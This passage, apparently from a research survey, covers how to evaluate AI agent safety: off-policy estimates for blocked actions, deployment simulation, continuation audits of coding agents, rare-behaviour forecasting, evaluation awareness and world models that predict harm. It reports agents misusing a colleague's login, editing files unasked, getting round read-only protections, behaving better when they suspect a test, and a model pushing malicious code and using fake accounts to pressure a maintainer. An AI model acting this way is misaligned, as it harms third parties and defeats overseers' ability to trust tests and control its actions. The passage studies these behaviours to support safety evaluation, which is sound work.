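Sachdeva and colleagues also prove how wrong the weighted estimate becomes when the old system never took some actions. The estimate omits what those actions would have contributed, and no amount of data of the same kind corrects this. In their example, outcomes range from −1 to 0. A good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7, but the bad one takes untested actions 60% of the time. If those actions always produce the worst outcome, they account for −0.6 of its score. The records contain none of them, so the bad policy also appears to score −0.1 and a developer could choose it.

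They compare three responses:

- The developer can forbid untested actions altogether, which is safe but rules out some good ones.
- The developer can estimate the missing outcomes, which works only as well as the estimates.
- The developer can limit how often a new policy may take untested actions. Sachdeva and colleagues found this particularly effective.

A fourth response is to experiment only where the records have gaps. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses old data for actions the old system tried and saves live trials for those it didn't. A company could likewise use its whole risk budget on kinds of commands its gate had always blocked.

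The developer can also ask a narrower question. *DOLCE* (2025) describes research that replaces the original policy with one that can be evaluated from the records. For a gate, this might mean estimating what would happen if every action that sometimes runs ran a little more often. The estimate is useful for small adjustments but doesn't cover actions that never run.

Li's evaluator reports the value of a policy as "not identified" if the policy would use a tool that the old system never tried. But two such policies may still be comparable. If both would use the untested tool in the same 20% of tasks, its unknown effect is the same for both, so the difference between them depends only on the other 80%. A company could therefore learn that one agent does less harm than another without knowing how much harm either does.

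Random release can't fill every gap in the records, because a gate can't release a command that the agent has never proposed. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes actions that are missing from the records only in some situations from completely new actions, which are missing in all of them. An agent's unproposed actions may be completely new.

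### How much tasting is enough?

In *Apple Tasting and Nearly One-Sided Learning* (1992), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied a simple version of the gate's problem. Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner must taste or discard each one. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Start with a learner that would do well if it always found out the truth. Over T apples, it would taste at most M₊ bad ones and discard at most M₋ good ones. To make it work when discarded apples reveal nothing, let it taste everything it wants to taste, plus each apple it would discard with probability √(M₋/T). The expected number of mistakes is then at most

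M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

The formula balances bad apples tasted against good apples discarded. If the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability p, it tastes at most about pT extra bad apples. It wrongly discards about 1/p good apples before discovering each of its M₋ errors, so it discards about M₋/p good apples in total. The sum of the two losses is smallest when p = √(M₋/T).

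With 10,000 apples, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then makes at most 410 mistakes on average, compared with 14 if it always learned the truth. With a million apples, it should taste 0.2% and would make at most 4,010 mistakes on average. The maximum share of mistakes falls from 4.1% to 0.4%. The share of discards it needs to taste also keeps falling as the number of apples grows, but never reaches zero.

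Raman and colleagues prove that problems fall into three classes. In the easiest, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit however large the number of apples, T, becomes. In the next it must grow like √T, and in the hardest it grows in proportion to T. If exactly one kind of apple is bad, a learner that tastes everything until it finds the bad kind makes only one mistake. If exactly one of infinitely many kinds is good, no method can keep mistakes from growing like √T. A gate can therefore learn with few mistakes when harm is the exception, provided that the one mistake is acceptable.

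In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) later showed that a learner can succeed without randomness, with a slightly weaker guarantee. Such a learner would not provide the known release probabilities that weighting needs. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which apple to consider next. For some problems, the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples, although for many it still grows roughly like the square root of that number. A company with a backlog of blocked commands could use this approach by choosing the order in which to test them.

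All these results count every mistake equally. Suppose instead that tasting a bad apple is 10,000 times as harmful as discarding a good one. Repeating the calculation for 10,000 apples gives a tasting rate of one in 5,000, or about two extra tastes. That is too few to correct even one of the learner's errors in most runs, and if both apples were bad, tasting them would do more harm than throwing away every apple in the orchard's delivery. The learner does better not to taste any of the apples it would otherwise discard.

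### When could a company release an AI agent's blocked actions?

Stripe knew the amount of every payment before releasing it, an advantage that the overseer of an AI agent often lacks. But a company can limit the possible losses from some of an agent's actions. Before letting an agent delete a remote branch, it can copy the branch elsewhere and check that the copy works. It can also set a firm spending limit on commands that start servers. If the limit is $50 per command and the company releases 5% of 1,000 such commands, it can't lose more than about $2,500 in server charges. It can run some other commands on a disposable copy of the system, as Li did, although the copy may not reproduce everything that would happen in the real one.

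Some actions have no such limit. Nobody can withdraw a confidential report after outsiders have read it, and an email to customers affects people who never agreed to a test. Random release is also least informative about rare disasters. Suppose a company releases ten blocked commands, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000. There is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss is below 26% per command.

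A reasonable policy is therefore to release some blocked actions, never release others, and report what remains unknown. In the invented example, the gate let 97 harmful actions through and blocked 300 other actions. The company decides that 20 of the 300 are too dangerous to release and lets a random 20% of the remaining 280 run. Of those 56 actions, 14 prove harmful, which suggests about 70 harmful actions among the 280, with a 95% range of roughly 42 to 99. Because the 20 excluded actions might all be harmless or all harmful, the gate's recall is between about 30% and 55%. Without any releases, it could have been anywhere from 0% to 76%. The releases allowed 14 harmful actions, but the company had made sure that the effects of each would be reversible or minor.

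The gate sometimes misclassifies actions, as the example of the old build files showed, so protection should come from the backup, the spending limit or the disposable copy rather than from the gate classifying an action as safe.

Retries are a problem here, as they are with randomly assigned reviewers. With a 5% release rate, an agent that attempts the same blocked command ten times has a 40% chance of getting it through. Stripe had the same problem with fraudsters who try a card repeatedly. Manapat's solution was to make one random decision per payment session, because the weights are valid only if cases are independent. For an agent, the company could make one random decision per session for each kind of action and apply it to every retry. It should also wait before calling a released action harmless, as Stripe waited for disputes, because a missing file may go unnoticed for weeks.

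### Is it fair to expose people to risk for data?

The frauds that Stripe let through harmed businesses, because, as Manapat explained, the business that made the sale usually loses the money when a cardholder disputes a payment. A better model mostly benefits other businesses later. This objection is strongest in medicine, where Dudík and colleagues note that ethical concerns often lead researchers to study past records instead of trying out treatment rules on patients.

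One risk is experimenting on people without their consent. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) points out that Facebook runs many experiments on its users, often without their knowledge, but the paper also cites the view that experiments often benefit the people in them. *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019) argues that a system that experiments should give guarantees to each person individually, because good average results are not enough.

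A gate could follow that principle by releasing an action only when the user would gain from it on average. Suppose a blocked command has a 95% chance of saving the user $10 worth of work and a 5% chance of doing $100 of damage. Running it would gain the user $4.50 on average. This rule would allow many releases near the gate's threshold and hardly any of the most dangerous actions. The company could also tell users about the releases and pay for any damage.

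The main reply to the objection is that a gate that never experiments also does harm, which nobody measures. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan notes that wrongly blocking a payment costs the merchant revenue. In Manapat's figures, a rule that looked prudent would have stopped 20,000 honest purchases, and Stripe could estimate that number only because it had let some of the payments through. A coding agent's gate may likewise block thousands of useful commands, and its users will waste time on workarounds or turn the gate off.

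This reply is convincing when the people at risk are also the ones harmed by needless blocking. It is much weaker for third parties. Someone whose medical records an agent might publish gains nothing from the agent's extra freedom, so the harm that needless blocking does to others is no reason to expose that person to the risk.

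## Can replaying real sessions show what a new model would do?

Before releasing a new model, developers can put it into situations from real past sessions and record its behaviour to study whether it would propose something that the old model never did. Random release of blocked commands can't show this, because it reveals only the effects of commands that an agent has already proposed.

### Deployment Simulation

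OpenAI published its version of this method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
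4. Use an AI grader with fixed instructions to count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

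They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. Because the usual prompts are selected from old failures, a model can improve on them while getting worse in ordinary conversations.

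Predicting exact rates was harder. The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming no change from GPT-5.2. But the simulation gave the closer estimate in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without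 the errors it introduced, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A firmer limit is that replay can miss rare behaviour. The GPT-5.4 study used about 700,000 conversations, and the researchers calculated that they could be confident of finding a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000. Even then, they assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared ten times. OpenAI says the method can measure the rate of a behaviour only if it occurs in at least about one in 200,000 messages.

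The sample also left out business customers, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files. If people behave differently in those conversations, or ask for riskier things, the forecasts don't reflect that.

### Why the new model must write its own replies

Off-policy evaluation would instead reweight the old model's replies, but each word fragment multiplies a reply's weight by another factor, just as each step multiplies a session's weight. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of the 500 fragments in a reply, the reply's weight is 1.05^500, or about 40 billion. A replay avoids this problem because the new model writes its own replies and each one counts once.

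However, this solves the problem for only one step. The probability of a stretch of a session has three parts:

P(history) × P(reply | history) × P(what follows | history, reply).

Developers can give a new model the history from a recorded session and see how it replies. But the records contain only what followed the old model's reply, such as the user's next message or the output of a command. If the old agent listed the files in a folder and the new one tries to run a test, the log doesn't contain the test's result. Running the command on the live system could cause the damage that developers are trying to predict.

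For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply, because simulating more turns had not noticeably improved their early forecasts. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in a session, so stopping after one reply would miss most of its work. So they took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, and had another language model invent the tool results.

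As a test of realism, an AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services.

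A plausible tool result can still be wrong. The simulator might invent a convincing list of files that leaves out the password file the agent would have misused. Both the judge and the simulator were built on GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself provides better evidence, and it produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

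Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the forecasts were off by less than a factor of three on average. But errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds. Old chat records contain few situations like those that coding agents face.

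### Continuing real coding sessions

Researchers can also start from public records of coding agents at work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, published in November 2026, used 100 real sessions. An AI model chose a natural place to cut each session. The session then continued for up to three exchanges, with a second model, the auditor, writing the user's messages and the tool results, and the model under test writing the agent's part. A judge then scored only what the agent did after the cut.

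The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations. The researchers used all 100 sessions in every situation to test three models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 900 audits.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
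| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6% to 31% |
| A file that the task requires changing is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87% to 94% |

Each model had the highest rate in one of the situations, so a ranking based on any single situation would have been misleading.

The continuations were about as realistic as the sessions they came from. A judge compared each transcript with 30 other real sessions and chose the more realistic of each pair. It preferred the audits 42% of the time and their source sessions 43% of the time. It preferred scenarios that an AI model built from scratch only 29% of the time. This check covered 90 audits, all based on the same ten sessions.

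Like tests with planted commands, the audits can't show how often these situations arise in real use. The rates in the table are conditional on the situation, so to estimate the overall rate, a developer would need

P(action) = P(situation) × P(action | situation).

If a model uses a colleague's login in 6% of cases like the one in the audit, and such cases arise in one session out of 10,000, the model would misuse a login six times per million sessions. Deployment Simulation estimates the overall rate directly, but would need an enormous sample to find something this rare.

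Even the conditional rates may be too low. In some of the login audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse it. If this happened in half of 100 audits, six misuses would be 12% of the audits in which the agent saw the login, rather than 6%.

The agents may have got round the protection on read-only files so often because they thought it was a mistake. The researchers therefore repeated those audits with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Kimi K3 still got round the protection in 13 of 100 audits, while the other two models never did.

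### What zero incidents can rule out

A model that never misbehaves in 100 audits might still do so in the next one. By the same calculation as for random audits of a monitor, zero events in n independent trials leaves a 95% upper limit on the event's probability p of about

p ≤ 3/n.

For the two models that obeyed the written rule in all 100 audits, the true rate of breaking it could therefore be as high as 3%.

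The limit still allows many incidents in a widely used system. If a developer grades 100,000 replies and finds no examples of a harmful behaviour, the true rate could be 0.003%, or 30,000 incidents in a billion replies. With a million clean replies, there could still be 3,000. To rule out more than ten incidents in a billion replies, the developer would need about 300 million clean ones.

These figures assume that the grader detects every incident. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The figures also assume that the test prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive, since sampling more replies to the same prompts reveals little about other prompts.

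### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Developers can sometimes learn more from the same number of prompts by measuring how close the model comes to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful response, even if the model would usually respond safely. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as they tried more prompts.

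Let Q(n) be the probability for the most dangerous of n prompts. In their method,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have about a one in 465 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

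The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

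They also forecast whether different system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job, would lead it to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing the bad option were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on the questions that mattered most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the model likely to choose that option. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not show what it would do as an agent.

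A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is an upper limit of 3/n with no estimate. However, Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and they assumed that the mix of prompts would stay the same. In the earlier example of backups deleted when a disk is full, the forecast could miss the danger if no test prompt involved anything like a full disk.

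A newer approach, described by Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alters a copy of the model until it often produces the rare behaviour. To estimate how often the original model would produce it, the researchers weight each output by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16. This is impressive for such rare events, but the researchers used small language models and events they could define exactly, and they held each prompt fixed. Developers would still have to specify the dangerous action in advance.

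### When the model suspects a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is becoming harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave very differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task, but it suggests that an obvious clue in a test could make a model like Fable 5.2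 look much more honest than it is.

Developers can't reliably tell from what a model writes whether it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, cites tests by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. In the continuation audits, agents voiced possible suspicion in five of 900 cases, about as rarely as in the real sessions. This suggests the audits contained few obvious clues, but it is weak evidence that the agents had no suspicions.

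For a forecast to be accurate, a model needs to suspect an evaluation equally often in the test and in real use. Replay comes much closer to this than traditional tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. A more capable model might notice smaller flaws in a replay. In one of the continuation audits, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

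A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

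Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A model that attacks whenever it believes a target is simulated is dangerous if that belief is often wrong.

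Good behaviour in the recreated exercise is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less, but AISI found that they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test would help separate these explanations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that Anthropic reports how often suspicion of being tested influences Mythos 5.2's choices but says little about how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

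### What behaviour in one setting implies about another

Even a perfect record of how an agent behaves in one setting may not determine what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for an idealised agent in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about what its actions do are correct in the original setting. An observer knows the results of each action there, but not how the agent thinks the world works.

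In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for 20 of those 40, and treatment B works for all 40. Each treatment also works for 20 of the other 60 patients. The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Nobody has seen how the 60 patients with healthy blood pressure would respond to either treatment. Treatment A could work for anywhere from 20 to 80 of the 100 patients, and treatment B for 40 to 100. These are worst-case bounds of the kind Manski uses for missing outcomes. Because the ranges overlap, the AI could believe either treatment is better, and either belief would fit everything the observer has seen.

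An observer can rule out an action if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that treatment A worked for 30 of those 90 and treatment B for 80. With the second drug, A would work for 30 to 40 patients in total and B for 80 to 90, so the AI wouldn't choose A. The more common the new conditions were in the old setting, the more an observer can predict.

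Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and the change could be anything, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data they have. Real agents may be harder to predict than the idealised one, since they can have mistaken beliefs or pursue a goal slightly different from the one their developers measure. Both possibilities widen the ranges. Observing the agent in several settings narrows them, as does knowing more about how it thinks causes and effects are connected.

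The same reasoning applies to a model that can tell tests from real use. If it recognised every observed session as a test, its behaviour in those sessions alone wouldn't rule out any action in real use. Replay reduces this problem because the situations it uses are hard to distinguish from real ones, but those situations have to come from past sessions. If a developer gives a new model access to a company's payment system for the first time, no earlier session can show what it would do with the money.

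## Can harm be judged without letting it happen?

Even if a replay shows that a new model would run a dangerous command, its developers still have to work out how much harm the command would do. Running it would tell them, but could cause the harm. Instead, a person can judge the action just before it happens, or judge a prediction of its consequences. Researchers have tried both, first in video games and later with robots and language-model agents.

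### Stopping an agent just before the harm

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn to play a game without ever causing a catastrophe. They chose one outcome to count as catastrophic in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. A classifier trained to imitate the researcher's decisions then took over for the rest of training.

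The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier failed badly after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the classifier didn't detect the danger. The agent benefited from dying at the right moment because it could then replay the first level for more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training examples, and the retrained version let through a twentieth as many deaths.

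For comparison, the researchers penalised some agents for catastrophes but did not block the catastrophes. These agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone and so stopped receiving the penalty. With further training, it gradually lost this behaviour and entered the zone again.

The method's main cost was the time of the person watching:

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

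For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples at that stage would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year, because agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room where they could fall to their deaths.

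The researchers had also chosen catastrophes that a person could see coming and prevent with a single action. Anyone watching Pong can tell where the paddle is about to go, but a reviewer reading a command that runs an unfamiliar script may not know what it will do. Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent might instead learn how its environment works from safe experience and use that knowledge to identify dangerous actions without trying them. Chemists similarly avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

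### Rating behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of this kind called ReQueST. It relies on a *world model*, which predicts what would follow from an action.

1. Train the world model on records of past behaviour.
2. Use it to invent sequences of behaviour that would be informative to ask about.
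3. Have a person label each step of these sequences as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train a reward model on the labels, then return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. Let the agent plan with both models, choosing the actions whose predicted results score highest.

A person can therefore label a disaster that the agent has never caused. ReQueST searches for four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

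- **Uncertain behaviour.** The method trains several reward models on the same labels and looks for behaviour on which they disagree.
- **Behaviour with a high predicted reward.** If the person labels it as bad, the label corrects a mistake that the agent would otherwise have exploited.
- **Behaviour with a low predicted reward.** This adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which may be rare in ordinary records.
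- **Novel behaviour.** The method looks for sequences unlike any the person has already labelled.

An unrestricted search could produce nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the map. ReQueST therefore chooses the sequence τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ).

J(τ) measures how well the sequence meets one of the four aims, p(τ) is its probability according to the world model, and λ sets the penalty for unrealistic behaviour. Suppose one sequence has a J of 5 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, while another has a J of 3 and a probability of 1 in 10. The first scores higher when λ is 0 (5 against 3), but the second scores higher when λ is 1 (0.7 against −1.9). A high penalty keeps the questions understandable but may exclude the unlikely accident that is most important to label.

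The best setting varied between tasks. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when every invented step had to follow from the world model's predictions. Leaving out the search for low-reward behaviour hurt performance most in this game, because the car rarely left the road in ordinary records.

In a navigation task, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner farthest from the trap and rarely went near it, but in the test it started beside the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baseline methods used feedback only on places the agent had visited in training. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

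The test was an easy one for ReQueST, however. The "users" were a program that knew exactly where the goal and the trap were. The researchers also wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them from data, and set λ to zero. ReQueST could thus get a correct label for any point on the map. The experiment shows the value of asking about places an agent has never been, but it didn't test whether a learned world model would describe those places correctly or whether real people would label them correctly.

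### Tests with real people and real robots

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect three apples from a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the platform while trying to stay on it, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. The world model then generated video clips of invented behaviour. Contractors spent another ten hours rating the clips by drawing a curve that showed how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

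Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times before learning to stay on the platform. All the falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the conventional one collected all three.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure. The new agent was about as safe as the first, even though its world model was trained without any falls. This probably worked because the recordings still showed the edge of the platform and the contractors gave low ratings for getting close to it. Some harms happen without such warning signs. As Rahtz and colleagues note, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Deleting a database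 is similar, since a world model trained on months of harmless queries would have few near misses to learn from.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, used short predictions to make it easier for people to intervene. A person supervising a simulated car sees its predicted path over the next second and takes control if the path leads to a crash. The correction also becomes training data for the next few predicted positions, on the assumption that it would still be right there. After 10,000 steps of training, the agent completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best existing method. The person had been in control for 2,900 of those training steps, compared with 4,900 for the existing method. Applying each correction to the next four predicted positions worked best. The correction increasingly differed from what the person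 would have done at positions further ahead.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how a robotics team at Google DeepMind checked some predicted dangers on a real robot. The team edited pictures of the robot's workspace to add hazards, then used a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would see as it acted. In one video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

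The video model also ranked eight versions of the robot's control software accurately on ordinary tasks, although it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. Its videos lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The recreated scenes show that the method can find real dangers, but not how many it misses.

### Predicting the effects of a software agent's actions

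For an agent that works with software, the world model can be a language model that invents tool results, as in the replays of coding sessions. The agent can then "delete" a folder or "send" an email without affecting anything, but the invented results may be wrong.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% for an emulator of this kind published in 2024. It also found that tests in more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks. Emulation may therefore flag some dangers that aren't real and miss others that are, though the tests may have differed in other ways too. Simulated users cause similar problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which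 language model played the user.

An emulator is more likely to be right if it has access to the code behind an action. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models with that access, and cautions that good results don't establish accuracy in environments whose rules are unstated. In the earlier example of the old build files, an emulator that hadn't read the project's script would probably have reported a successful build.

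Some developers now use predicted consequences to decide whether an action should run. Researchers first gave web agents such predictions to help them finish tasks, and *SeerGuard* (2026) applies the idea to the safety of agents that operate phones. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets one project working by changing the computer's main version of the programming language Python, but breaks other programs that depend on the old version. The SafePred system uses a language model to predict the immediate and longer-term effects of each action, compares them with written safety policies, and sends risky actions back to the agent for revision. It scored above 97.6% for safety on two benchmarks.

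But a high safety score doesn't prove that the predictions were accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* by corrupting the predictions given to a similar gate. The table shows results for one agent on office-style tasks, with both scores out of 100.

| Information given to the gate and agent | Safety | Task completion |
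|---|---|---|
| No predictions and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from running the action in a sealed copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictions produced the best safety score, but the agent completed very little of its work. Much of a gate's apparent benefit can therefore come from obstructing the agent, whether or not the gate identifies real dangers. Even accurate results from a sealed copy left the safety score at 84.7, because a harmful action can still follow a harmless one.

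Zhao and colleagues also compared the predictions of seven models with what had happened in recorded sessions. Because most actions were safe, some models had high overall accuracy even though they missed many of the risky ones. Several models missed a far larger share of the risks that arose after the next action than of the risks in the next action itself. Requiring a prediction before each action took about six times as much text processing as running the agent without predictions.

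### How comparisons can distort a world model

A world model also needs to know how likely each outcome is. Rare outcomes provide little data, so developers might ask a judge which of two predicted outcomes is closer to what really happened. They could then train the world model with the formula commonly used for reward models, which sets the chance that outcome w beats outcome l at

p(w) / (p(w) + p(l)).

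This can teach the model false probabilities even if the judge is always right. Suppose a command deletes all of 100 files half the time and none of them the other half. The judge compares the predictions "none", "50" and "all" in pairs. When the command deletes nothing, the judge ranks "none" first, "50" second and "all" last. When it deletes everything, the order reverses. Each prediction therefore wins half its comparisons against each of the others, and the formula fits best when all three have the same probability. The model ends up giving a one in three chance to the command deleting exactly 50 files, which never happens.

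*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that found this effect. A language model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube past a protected object. Each push had 12 possible outcomes, including hitting the object or dropping the cube. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction, so they knew exactly how often each outcome occurred. At first, the model's estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

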